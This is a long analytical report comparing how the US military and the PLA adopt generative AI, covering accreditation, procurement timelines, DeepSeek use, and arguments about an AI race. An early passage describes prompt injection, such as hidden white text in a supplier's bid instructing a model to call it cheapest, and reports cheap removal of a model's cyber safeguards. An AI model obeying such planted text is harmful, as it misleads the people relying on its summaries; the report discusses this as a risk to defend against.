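Wrong answers are the most ordinary of these risks, and security approval may make them more dangerous if staff assume that a secure tool is also reliable. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine there was "a risk of overconfidence" in these systems. GenAI.mil's users were sending about half a million requests per weekday in the spring. If one answer in a hundred contained a serious error, users would receive 5,000 such answers a day on a fully accredited network. Security requirements don't guarantee accuracy nearer the battlefield either. The Army excluded companies that failed its security requirements from its new command system, but Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) still lists inaccurate AI beside cyberattacks among the threats.

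Both militaries rely on people to check what generative AI produces. The Air Force's FAQ makes users responsible for validating what NIPRGPT produced, and the PLA researchers who support DeepSeek also want human oversight. Human checking works for a memo that its author understands, but it works less well when people use the tool because they don't have time to read the sources.

Hidden instructions are a more deliberate threat. A language model receives the user's request and any attached documents as one stream of text, and it can wrongly treat a sentence in a document as a command. An attacker could put a line in tiny white letters in a supplier's proposal, telling the model to describe the bid as the cheapest. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The attack can succeed even when every access control works, because an authorised user can open the document on an approved network.

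Malicious text in a chatbot's input may lead to a misleading summary, but it could do much more damage through an agent that can send email or change records. An agent with no internet connection cannot post files to an outsider's server, but it could still delete a supply record or give a commander a false report. The risk is acute for the PLA units that want models to read foreign news and social media, because the people those units are watching write some of the text.

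Some models resist these attacks better than others. In a study of seven Chinese developers, CNAS (2026) reported that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. The figure does not cover every Chinese model, and later versions may do better. But an accreditor who examined only the servers would miss such differences and approve resistant and vulnerable models alike.

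Political restrictions are trained into the weights of Chinese models, so disconnecting a model from the internet does not remove them. CNAS found that Chinese systems were becoming more ideologically aligned with the Party with each new model, and the chairman of the House Select Committee on China has accused DeepSeek of altering its outputs to satisfy censorship rules. Both are critics of Beijing, but China's published rules for public models are consistent with their claims.

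A PLA unit could retrain its copy of a model to remove political controls. The House committees wrote that anyone can strip the safeguards against cyberattacks from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The same method would probably stop a model from refusing political questions, but a political slant in the model's factual claims would be harder to find and remove. An officer might also hesitate to order changes that make a military model follow the Party line less closely, even to get a more accurate estimate of how Taiwan would respond to a blockade.

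Congress has banned DeepSeek from the Pentagon, but a company can download a Chinese model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. A ban on one developer's name would not catch a relabelled copy of Qwen, and a check of the cloud hosting it might not either. The committees want a standard that lets buyers identify the underlying model. In November 2026, FedRAMP's marketplace began listing the outside resources that each certified service relies on, which could help if providers have to include the models they started from.

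## How fast each military moves from a new model to its users

Security approval takes up only part of the time between a model's release and the day a clerk or analyst can use it. The military also has to decide it wants the model, choose a supplier, build a service around it and tell people to use it. A claim about institutional speed could refer to the time between any two of these steps, so it means little without a start date and an end date.

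Announcement dates can make a military look faster at adopting AI than it is. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes a January 2024 study by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University on using AI to coordinate weapons in a battle at sea. Six days after the study was published, the Chinese military announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea. But the university almost certainly bid before the study came out, so the six days are only the gap between two announcements. It had also signed six other defence contracts for AI since the start of 2023. The project was not about generative AI.

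### The dated record

These are the main intervals that public sources allow.

| Military | Start | End | Interval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | ChatGPT opens to the public, November 2022 | The Air Force opens NIPRGPT, June 2024 | About 18 months | AFRL |
| US | ChatGPT opens to the public, November 2022 | GenAI.mil opens, December 9, 2025 | About 3 years | DefenseScoop |
| US | ChatGPT opens to the public, November 2022 | ChatGPT opens on GenAI.mil, August 31, 2026 | 45 months | Vincent |
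| US | OpenAI announces ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, February 9, 2026 | ChatGPT opens on GenAI.mil, August 31, 2026 | 203 days | OpenAI; Vincent |
| US | GenAI.mil opens, December 9, 2025 | NIPRGPT closes, December 31, 2025 | 22 days | DefenseScoop |
| PLA | A buyer, probably a PLA body, requests a disease-warning model, November 2024 | The buyer ranks the bids, December 2024 | About 1 month | Haver |
| PLA | DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | A unit in Anhui requests a cyber range that works with DeepSeek, March 2025 | About 2 months | McFaul and Bresnick |
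| PLA | DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | Reports appear of DeepSeek in PLA hospitals, March 23, 2025 | About 2 months | FDD |
| PLA | DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | Suppliers have won contracts for DeepSeek tools, by October 2025 | 9 months at most | Jamestown Foundation |

ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil 45 months after its public launch, about 14 months after the Pentagon's June 2025 agreement with OpenAI, and 203 days after OpenAI's announcement. The last figure is the fairest measure of the work itself, because engineers began building the military version in February. Official forecasts were too optimistic throughout. When GenAI.mil opened, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini, but ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months, and Claude never arrived. Even in mid-June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported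 a date that was nearly two months too early.

The PLA issued the Anhui notice two months after R1's release, but the notice was a request, so the interval doesn't show when anyone received a tool. Haver found a notice naming DeepSeek from February 2025, which would shorten the interval to about one month. Reuters counted a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek (NDTV, *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*). It also looked at a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs, but could not confirm that anyone had fulfilled it, according to DroneXL (2025). The contracts that the Jamestown Foundation found are from a later stage of procurement, but no delivery date for a language model bought by the PLA seems to be public.

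The hospital reports are the best evidence of how fast the PLA adopts new models, because they concern working systems. The general hospital of the Central Theatre Command, which is responsible for defending Beijing, announced an "embedded deployment" of DeepSeek's R1-70B, according to Notebookcheck. Patient data stays on the hospital's own servers. The hospital could plausibly have done this within two months, because it only had to download the model and connect it to its records. The 70-billion-weight version is much weaker than the full R1. FDD also reports that the defence mobilisation office in Nanjing issued a manual on using DeepSeek to plan emergency evacuations.

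Measuring both militaries from ChatGPT's release reverses the order and puts the US first. The Air Force opened NIPRGPT about 18 months after the release, while the reports from PLA hospitals came after nearly 28. The PLA may have started earlier than those reports suggest. According to FDD, the Chinese Communist Party had previously tried to censor reports that the military was using Ernie, another Chinese model, in non-combat roles.

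The number of users a new model reaches also matters, because one hospital can install it long before the rest of a force can use it. The Department of War says GenAI.mil passed a million users in two months. No published figure shows how long the PLA has taken to reach even a thousand.

### The Pentagon's buying rules

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul of Georgetown wrote in Foreign Affairs that American military procurement has long moved at a "glacial pace", according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's technology programmes, conceded that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, includes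 procurement reforms.

Faster procurement would have done little to get ChatGPT to military users sooner, because the Pentagon already had an agreement with OpenAI and most of the 203 days went to building a separate version and testing its security. The Georgetown researchers also think procurement reform will not be enough. They want AI laboratories to place engineers and data scientists inside the military to help with the work that begins after a contract is signed. Writing after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, they worried that such public confrontations would make these partnerships harder.

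### Hegseth's 30-day deadline

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on January 9, addresses the steps after the contract. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He ordered the CDAO to arrange with AI companies for their latest models to reach the force within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. It was the department's third AI strategy in about four years (Forecast International, *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, 2026), so the earlier ones had evidently not solved the problem.

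Hegseth also tried to weaken the offices that could block new models. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not written into law. He told the CDAO to get offices to accept each other's security approvals quickly, and gave anyone who refuses a CDAO request for data seven days to justify the refusal. In remarks reported by Lopez, he said the department now treats slow approvals as "operational risks". He also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what its users intend.

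The strategy names seven "pace-setting projects", each under one accountable leader. GenAI.mil is one of them, and Hegseth wants it to offer models at every classification level. Each project had six months, until July 2026, to give its future users a working demonstration. Every service and command had 30 days to name at least three of its own projects to follow the same approach. The CDAO must measure how quickly projects deploy and how much people use them, and continued funding will depend largely on these figures. That should make it easier to close tools that nobody uses, but it also gives every office a reason to report whichever user count makes its projects look best.

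ChatGPT's 203 days can't be compared directly with Hegseth's 30-day deadline. The deadline runs from a new model's release, while the 203 days run from an announcement about a product that had been public for years. Adding a new supplier also takes more work than updating a model from a supplier already on the portal. Comparing each new Gemini version's public release date with the date it reached GenAI.mil would be a better test. The department does not seem to have published these intervals, even though Hegseth ordered the CDAO to track them.

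The deadline may also put pressure on the wrong organizations. A company that cannot deliver new versions quickly could lose a contract, but DISA and the NSA, which did much of the work on ChatGPT's approval, do not compete for contracts. A June 2026 executive order might help by letting the NSA examine advanced models before their public release. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a voluntary system in which developers submit models for government review so that they can fix flaws before release. Security staff who have already seen a model could start their approval work sooner. However, the review could also delay the release, in which case the 30 days would start later.

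### Replacing one tool with another

The Pentagon can move quickly when its leaders want to replace an existing tool. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT 22 days after GenAI.mil opened, partly because the contract behind NIPRGPT ended on December 31. Users lost their chat histories and workspaces, and their uploaded files did not move to the new portal automatically, according to DefenseScoop. The Air Force conceded in a memo that GenAI.mil might not meet every need.

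Removing Claude from classified work took more than six months, although Hegseth had ordered that directly as well. The difference probably comes from how people used the two tools. Someone who drafted memos in NIPRGPT could type the same request into Gemini the next morning. But Claude was part of Maven, so the department had to fit another model into a system that commanders were already using. Changing models may therefore get slower as the military builds them more deeply into its work, unless its engineers design systems in which models are easy to replace. Hegseth's strategy requires AI systems to use open interfaces so that outside companies can swap parts without the main contractor's help.

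### Short contracts and private suppliers in China

PLA units buy much of their experimental AI through the small contracts that Probasco and colleagues studied. Many of the requests set deadlines of three to six months, but the researchers could not tell whether suppliers met them. Many also excluded companies less than three years old, which shuts out some of the newest AI firms. The exclusion matters less for access to models, since an established contractor can install DeepSeek's weights even though DeepSeek was founded only in 2023.

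Between January 2023 and December 2024, 3,789 organisations bid for AI-related contracts and 1,560 won at least one, according to award notices collected by McFaul and colleagues. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 included a price, for a total of $535.5 million, or about $256,000 on average. There were 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The researchers call this a 16 percent increase, but it is 20 percent by their own figures.

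Companies that reported no state ownership won 764 of the contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. But 25 organisations still won 23 percent of all the contracts. The study records the winners and contract values, but not how long units waited to receive what they had requested.

McFaul and colleagues offer a reason why outsiders can't see the later steps. They explain that a supplier that does well on a public contract may get follow-on work through private invitations or contracts with no competition. If a trial succeeds, the PLA may therefore buy the full version without publishing anything. Public notices would then show many small experiments and very few finished systems, whether or not the experiments led to full purchases.

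Private companies won a majority of the PLA contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation, which suggests that state firms are more cautious and slower to adapt. One of the largest contracts went to 100 Trust, the Shanxi server company, which is the only wholly private firm in the *xinchuang* programme.

In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article from The Diplomat reproduced by QOSHE, the policy analyst Charles Sun argues that because anyone can download DeepSeek, suppliers can no longer compete by having a better model. They compete instead on how quickly they can adapt it and install it for a military customer, which small technology companies do well. American chip controls also leave these companies dependent on Huawei hardware and on the state's goodwill, which gives them a reason to seek military work.

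The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Sun writes that the Jamestown Foundation examined hundreds of DeepSeek tenders, while the foundation itself reported dozens, so "a majority" may mean a small number of contracts. He also cites researchers at Xi'an Technological University, whose DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. That was the system's speed in a demonstration, and a military could still take years to decide whether to trust it.

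### Fraud and purges

In February 2026, the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force banned 100 Trust for a year over falsified bidding materials. The ban also covered the company's legal representative and its bidding agent. Sun's explanation is that short deadlines reward companies that exaggerate what they can do. The ban may delay expansions of existing systems as well as new contracts, since units that relied on 100 Trust might have to find another supplier. It is unclear whether the company can finish the work it had already won.

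The PLA suspended Beijing TopSec Network Security, a cybersecurity supplier, in 2024 over collusive bidding on an Army contract, then banned it for life in January 2026 after a two-year investigation, according to SecurityWeek. Wei reported in *China’s rocket force bans nearly 200 suppliers, evaluators after corruption investigation* that the Rocket Force ended nearly 200 partnerships with suppliers and the experts who evaluate them after finding forgery and collusion going back to 2016. Losing the evaluators may matter as much as losing the suppliers, because the military needs people who can judge whether a product works.

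A wider purge of the armed forces has also removed more than 100 senior officers, according to a CSIS database that Sun cites. Many of their cases involved procurement. The investigations now reach weapons researchers and the heads of defence companies. In March 2026 a court gave Tan Ruisong, the former chairman of the aircraft maker AVIC, a death sentence with a two-year reprieve for bribery and other crimes, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026).

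Purges could slow the adoption of AI by making officials afraid to sign contracts, but Sun suggests that the purges help private suppliers by breaking down old relationships between buyers and state firms. Procurement notices mentioning DeepSeek increased throughout 2025 while the investigations continued, so the purges have not stopped units from requesting AI so far. Any hesitation would more likely affect larger purchases, where officials have more to lose and the PLA publishes less.

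### What Chinese experts worried about, then and now

In the 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 that Bresnick studied, Chinese specialists complained about how the military collected and managed data, and about weak sensors, poor technical standards and inadequate testing. They doubted that communications would hold up in a major war. Many did not trust AI systems enough to use them in combat, and some feared that a faulty system would kill civilians, fire on friendly troops or start a war by mistake.

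With DeepSeek, a PLA unit that wants help with patient records or translation no longer needs to build a model or collect a huge set of its own data, because the model has already learned from public text. This helps to explain why the first reported uses were in hospitals. However, the PLA still lacks many of the datasets it would need for targeting, including classified images of military equipment and the electronic signatures of radars and weapons, according to The Decoder. Ordinary text from the internet cannot supply these.

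In 2025 defence researchers were still complaining that tests used small samples and gave results they could not repeat, this time about a model they had access to. The PLA's way of buying probably makes this harder to fix, because units that buy their own servers and their own copy of a model also have to test, secure and update it themselves. A hospital that discovers an error in DeepSeek's advice has no obvious way to warn the others. Separate closed networks also make it harder to pool data, though there is no public account of how the PLA shares information between these projects.

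The Pentagon has a similar problem with data. Hegseth's strategy orders every service to hand over a catalogue of its data within 30 days. A 2021 memorandum had already required this, so the services apparently did not comply the first time.

### Who is faster

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* argues that China moves faster. It holds that the contest depends on diffusion, meaning how quickly a promising tool spreads from an experiment to trusted use across a whole force. It describes the Pentagon as good at inventing things and bad at adopting them, while China can move a commercial technique through procurement into military use and then expand it with further contracts. Its main evidence is the study of 2,857 award notices. Those notices show broad experimentation, but they don't show a tool spreading from one unit to the rest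 of the PLA.

American officials claim to be ahead. Hegseth's strategy refers to an existing American lead in integrating AI. When ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement, an unnamed official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed" and deploying tools faster than its adversaries could adapt. Neither Hegseth nor the official supported the claim with a figure for the PLA.

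The dates suggest that PLA units are quicker to start experimenting with a new Chinese model, often within two months, because the weights are free and a unit can act alone. Only the Pentagon is known to have made a strong model available to more than a million people, which it did two months after opening the portal. The American lead is therefore in scale, and mostly on unclassified networks. That lead could be much smaller if the PLA has a large undisclosed service.

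The Foreign Policy Research Institute identifies three ways the American effort could stall. Sharing more data gives spies more to steal, the 30-day deadline could leave the department dependent on a few companies, and the services may ignore the orders. The third seems the most likely, given how little came of the 2021 order on data. The institute also recommends measuring the time to first operational use, to update a model and to withdraw a bad version. Withdrawal time rarely comes up in arguments about speed, but it would matter a great deal if a new model turned out to give wrong answers after a million people had started using it.

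## Whether the comparison supports the idea of an AI race

Officials who say that one military is adopting AI faster than the other usually want someone to act on it. They argue, roughly, that both militaries want the same things from AI, that the rival is ahead or catching up, and that the force that adopts AI faster will have an advantage in war. They conclude that their own side should speed up, drop rules that slow it down, or keep the technology away from the rival.

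The recommendation to hurry also makes sense only if hurrying leaves one's own side better off even after the rival reacts, a condition its supporters seldom state. If both militaries speed up by the same amount, neither gains a lead and both have less time to test the systems they use.

The Trump administration has made the race official policy in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objects that the plan treats AI as a contest with a single finish line, although neither country can fully dominate the technology. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China isn't a race and that it isn't worth running. Those are separate claims, because two countries can race for something of little value.

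### Whether the two militaries want the same thing

The two militaries want similar tools. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) make the best-documented case for this in *China's AI Arsenal*, drawing on thousands of purchase requests they collected at Georgetown. According to The Decoder, they found that some PLA projects mirror Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field large numbers of cheap drones, and CJADC2, its effort to connect sensors and weapons across all the services. Both militaries also want language models for paperwork, translation, programming and cyber operations.

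The reasons for the purchases differ more. PLA leaders distrust their chain of command and fear that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm them. The PLA has also requested systems to identify the political views of foreign populations, predict social unrest and manipulate what an adversary perceives. Bresnick and his co-authors contrast these systems with American decision aids such as Maven, which deal mostly with planning and managing forces. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the Pentagon's list of pilot projects includes information operations, and the Pentagon would be unlikely to publish the details.

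Much of the public argument about an AI race concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, rather than military uses of generative AI. Some American policymakers believe that the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent military advantage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which one of his co-authors wrote, points out that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. The plan aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's latest Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI, and the government has not gathered the country's chips into one large project.

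A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the real race to AGI as one mostly among US-based companies.

This is good evidence about China's published priorities, but a secret programme would not appear in a Five-Year Plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is suitably careful in concluding that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence "at any rate in public".

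The dispute over AGI matters less to the military comparison than either side suggests, because a PLA unit can want a translation system and a cyber range whether or not Beijing is pursuing AGI. It is a mistake to treat a purchase notice for a hospital records system as evidence of a contest for world dominance.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the think tank CNAS, objected to calling AI competition an "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals who build up weapons unusually fast in response to each other. AI is a general technology, and at the time it took up a tiny part of defence spending. Transformer's figures support him for those years. The Pentagon's request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but only to $1.8 billion, or about 0.2 percent of the $842 billion the department asked for. Spending has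 probably risen a good deal since, so this part of his case is weaker now.

Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous, because rivals who believed they were in a race might skimp on testing and field unsafe systems, and because faster automated warfare could leave people with less control. Those dangers don't depend on whether spending meets a scholarly definition of an arms race.

### Whether the rival is ahead or closing

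American advocates of speed disagree about who is winning. Hegseth claims the United States leads, while the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks China moves faster. Bresnick and colleagues think the United States still has advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, but that China is positioning itself to keep the gap narrow.

People who believe there is an AI race recommend moving faster almost regardless of which military leads. They say a country should hurry to catch up if it is behind, to keep its lead if it is ahead, and as a precaution if it doesn't know. Their argument therefore does not really depend on the comparison, and better data about the PLA would not change their minds.

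CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe, considers it impossible to know which country is ahead in military AI, or in which applications. This is slightly too pessimistic for generative AI. The Pentagon's known use is far larger than the PLA's, American laboratories have somewhat better models, and PLA units have been quick to request new Chinese ones. But these findings concern different things and have no common unit, so they can't be added up. People who say that one side is "ahead" are usually relying on one of these findings without saying so.

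CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) proposes assessing what Chinese systems can do instead of ranking countries. If a Chinese model can run a cyber campaign by itself, it threatens the United States whether or not an American model is better. CNAS argues that rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. By June the department had published only three, all weeks or months late.

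CNAS's proposal is the most useful alternative to the idea of a race, partly because anyone can test it. American officials cannot count the PLA's AI users, but they can download an open-weight model and find out whether it writes working exploits. CNAS still regards Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat, and it also wants a classified programme of hostile testing.

However, CNAS still makes some relative comparisons. It relies on a 2025 evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found DeepSeek-based agents 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Some threats also depend on relative capability. A model that finds a certain kind of software flaw is much less dangerous once defenders have a tool that finds it first. Thresholds work better for threats such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, because a better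 American model may be little protection. Testing a model would still not reveal whether a PLA unit was using it.

### Whether faster adoption brings an advantage

Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into warfare most rapidly and effectively wins. His company sold AI services to the Pentagon and had a $249 million deal with it in 2022. The Foreign Policy Research Institute finds the same premise in Hegseth's strategy, that "the side that learns and fields the fastest wins".

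"Effectively" is the more demanding word in Wang's claim. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, proposed a theory of what it requires in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that a force's ability to adopt an innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the organisation has to change. Few navies have built fleets around aircraft carriers, because carriers require a lot of both money and change. When an innovation is cheap but needs deep organisational changes, the richest military may fall behind a more flexible one.

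Language models are cheap to try, and using one to draft a memo changes little about how an office works. But using one in command requires officers to decide who checks the model's plans, who is responsible for a bad plan, and which units must share their data. Horowitz's theory would therefore predict quick adoption for paperwork and slow adoption for operations, which is roughly the pattern in the American evidence.

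The theory gives neither military much reason for confidence. The American services have been slow even to catalogue their data. CEPA doubts that the PLA has enough technically skilled people. Commanders gain little from getting options sooner if they must refer every choice upwards, and CEPA thinks the PLA's centralised decision-making may keep it from benefiting from AI advice.

Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power when they spread through a whole economy, which takes decades. A country benefits more if it has many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to many kinds of work, so the country that invents the most does not necessarily benefit the most.

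Ding's theory supports the race argument's claim that adoption matters more than owning the best model, but it undermines the case for racing. If the gains arrive over decades, a military loses little by getting a new model in 200 days instead of 30, and it may gain more from training the staff who have been waiting for courses. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, as GenAI.mil's first million users showed, but those users had mostly added a chatbot to existing routines. In Ding's account, the large gains come from changing the routines.

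Ding also disputes the idea that China is naturally good at diffusion. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023) found that China did much worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at producing them. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that a diffusion strategy suits China because it has strong industry, plenty of specialised data and many mid-level engineers. Ding measured past results and Ng described a strategy, so China may be trying to fix the weakness Ding found. Recent consumer figures lend some support to Ng's view. According to CNAS, Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users during the 2026 Spring Festival, although holiday giveaways helped. Such growth may not carry over to the military, where soldiers cannot adopt a tool just by downloading an app.

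Neither military has published direct evidence that language models help to win battles, and none of these theories replaces it. Bresnick and his co-authors note that the war in Ukraine has shown that using autonomous drones well is much harder than developing them. They also expect technological advantages to be hard to win and short-lived. Pentagon officials could take that as a reason to keep moving, but it also means that adopting a technology a few months late would rarely be decisive.

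Fast adoption can also create weaknesses. The PLA might substitute software for the judgment of its inexperienced officers, who could then misread a diplomatic signal or a military exercise. Some decision aids use public data, so an enemy could deceive them by flooding social media with false reports or interfering with commercial satellite images, and would gain more from doing so if a headquarters depended heavily on them.

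### One set of facts and opposite policies

US officials have cited an AI race with China to justify nearly contradictory policies. Under Joe Biden, officials who feared that China might reach AGI first restricted its access to advanced chips. Under Donald Trump, officials have used the race to argue for fewer rules at home and more American technology abroad. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". He preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips because he thought an export ban would push China to make its own.

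Bresnick has used the PLA's purchase requests to argue the reverse. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) calls the current policy a "tech détente" that began after Beijing restricted exports of rare earth minerals, and he warns that it may give up a long-term advantage for short-term calm. He and Sacks agree that the United States is competing with China, but they disagree about whether selling chips strengthens the PLA more than refusing to sell them strengthens Huawei. User counts and procurement notices cannot settle that disagreement.

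Companies and investors have also used the idea of a race to argue against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI has cited the race to argue against copyright limits on training data, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safeguards because they think a rival will not wait.

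The case for loosening civilian rules to speed military adoption is weak. The known causes of ChatGPT's 203-day wait to reach GenAI.mil were engineering and security testing, not state safety laws. Shortages of training and computing power have also limited the Pentagon, and repealing a law on model testing would provide neither. One could still argue that regulation would slow the laboratories and eventually weaken the military's models, but that argument needs evidence about how long the tests take and what they prevent.

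The case for cutting the Pentagon's internal safeguards is stronger, since approvals do take time. But the Pentagon already has little capacity to oversee AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Cutting oversight further would save little time if little oversight is taking place. The Foreign Policy Research Institute favours speed, but wants continuous testing and auditable records whenever a requirement is waived.

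Many of those who promote the idea of an AI race benefit from it. Palantir and Scale AI lobbied for a larger Pentagon AI budget and won large contracts. Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

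Critics have connections too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded CSET, the Georgetown centre whose research defenders of the race cite. The article also draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, so the two should count as one source. These connections don't make either side wrong, since a company that profits from warnings about Chinese cyber attacks may still be describing them accurately.

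The Internet Governance Project (2026) contrasts the belief that AI is so dangerous that countries must slow down together with the belief that America must beat China to it. These beliefs lead to conflicting policies, yet many of the most influential people in AI hold both. One way to reconcile them is to argue that the safer country should get there first and then slow down, but this works only if its lead is large enough to allow a pause.

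### Each military as the other's reason to hurry

American officials and researchers regularly cite Chinese activity to argue for action, as the House committees and McFaul and Bresnick did with PLA purchase notices in 2026.

Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a CNAS study of Chinese military writing, found that Chinese strategists had closely followed the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, an Obama-era effort to preserve the American technological lead, partly through AI and autonomous systems. In the same year China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American defence circles. By 2021 a US national commission on AI was recommending a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on the technology.

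Bresnick and his co-authors think Washington and Beijing are still pushing each other forward in such a cycle. Their main evidence is that Chinese projects resemble American ones. The PLA could be imitating the US military, but two militaries facing the same problem might also develop drone swarms independently. PLA Daily's early articles on generative AI were reactions to ChatGPT, an American company's product rather than a Pentagon programme. A PLA article from 2025 or 2026 that cited GenAI.mil or Maven as a reason to buy language models faster would be much better evidence, especially if a larger budget followed.

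A false belief about the rival can also drive the cycle. Seven years after Altman's warning about a Chinese Manhattan Project, the USCC advised Congress to set up an American programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. If Chinese leaders believe the United States is now running one, they have a reason to begin the project Altman described. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the broader point that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold.

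American talk of a race also seems to affect Chinese debates. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, attended a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, when the White House released its plan for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but the effect is plausible, because American companies similarly use China as an argument against safety rules.

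### When hurrying makes sense

The two militaries are not necessarily hurrying out of confusion. They have a real dispute over Taiwan, each plans for a war with the other, and a commander who ignored a rival's new cyber tools would be negligent. Even if a race starts only because both sides expect one, it is real once it has begun.

A simple model with invented numbers helps to separate the cases. Each military can either hurry or take time to test. A military that hurries loses 2 points through accidents and bad decisions, whatever its rival does. If only one hurries, it also gains points from its lead, and the other loses the same number. The table shows one side's result when that lead is worth 3 points and when it is worth 1.

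| What the two militaries do | Lead worth 3 | Lead worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take time to test | 0 | 0 |
| Only one's own side hurries | +1 | −1 |
| Only the rival hurries | −3 | −1 |
| Both hurry | −2 | −2 |

When the lead is worth 3, hurrying gives a better result whatever the rival does, so both sides hurry and end up at −2. Both would have been better off if both had tested. This is what people mean when they call a race tragic, and an agreement could help if each side could check that the other was keeping it. When the lead is worth 1, testing gives a better result whatever the rival does, so a military should take its time even without a treaty.

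Most of the documented uses of generative AI look like the second case. The United States would lose almost nothing if a PLA hospital had a better records assistant, and a Pentagon office would gain no wartime advantage by getting an untested one first. Cyber operations may look like the first case, since a lead of a few months can determine whether one side finds a flaw before the other repairs it. Targeting is harder to classify because the possible lead and the harm from a mistake are both large. Treating all of these uses as one race implies that they call for the same haste.

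Pentagon officials defend haste more broadly. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said that "unilateral disarmament" was the wrong answer to calls for a slowdown in AI development, as Graham reported. But the Pentagon would keep every model it already has if development of new ones slowed. The harm would be in falling behind later, and it would be greatest where a few months matter. Stanley's objection also applies only to slowing down alone. It doesn't rule out a joint slowdown with China, provided that each government could verify what the other was doing.

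### What Trump and Xi said about human control

The two presidents discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "standard guardrails" and possibly working together on them, but the summit produced no signed AI framework, according to The Next Web. The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI, The Standard reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said so.

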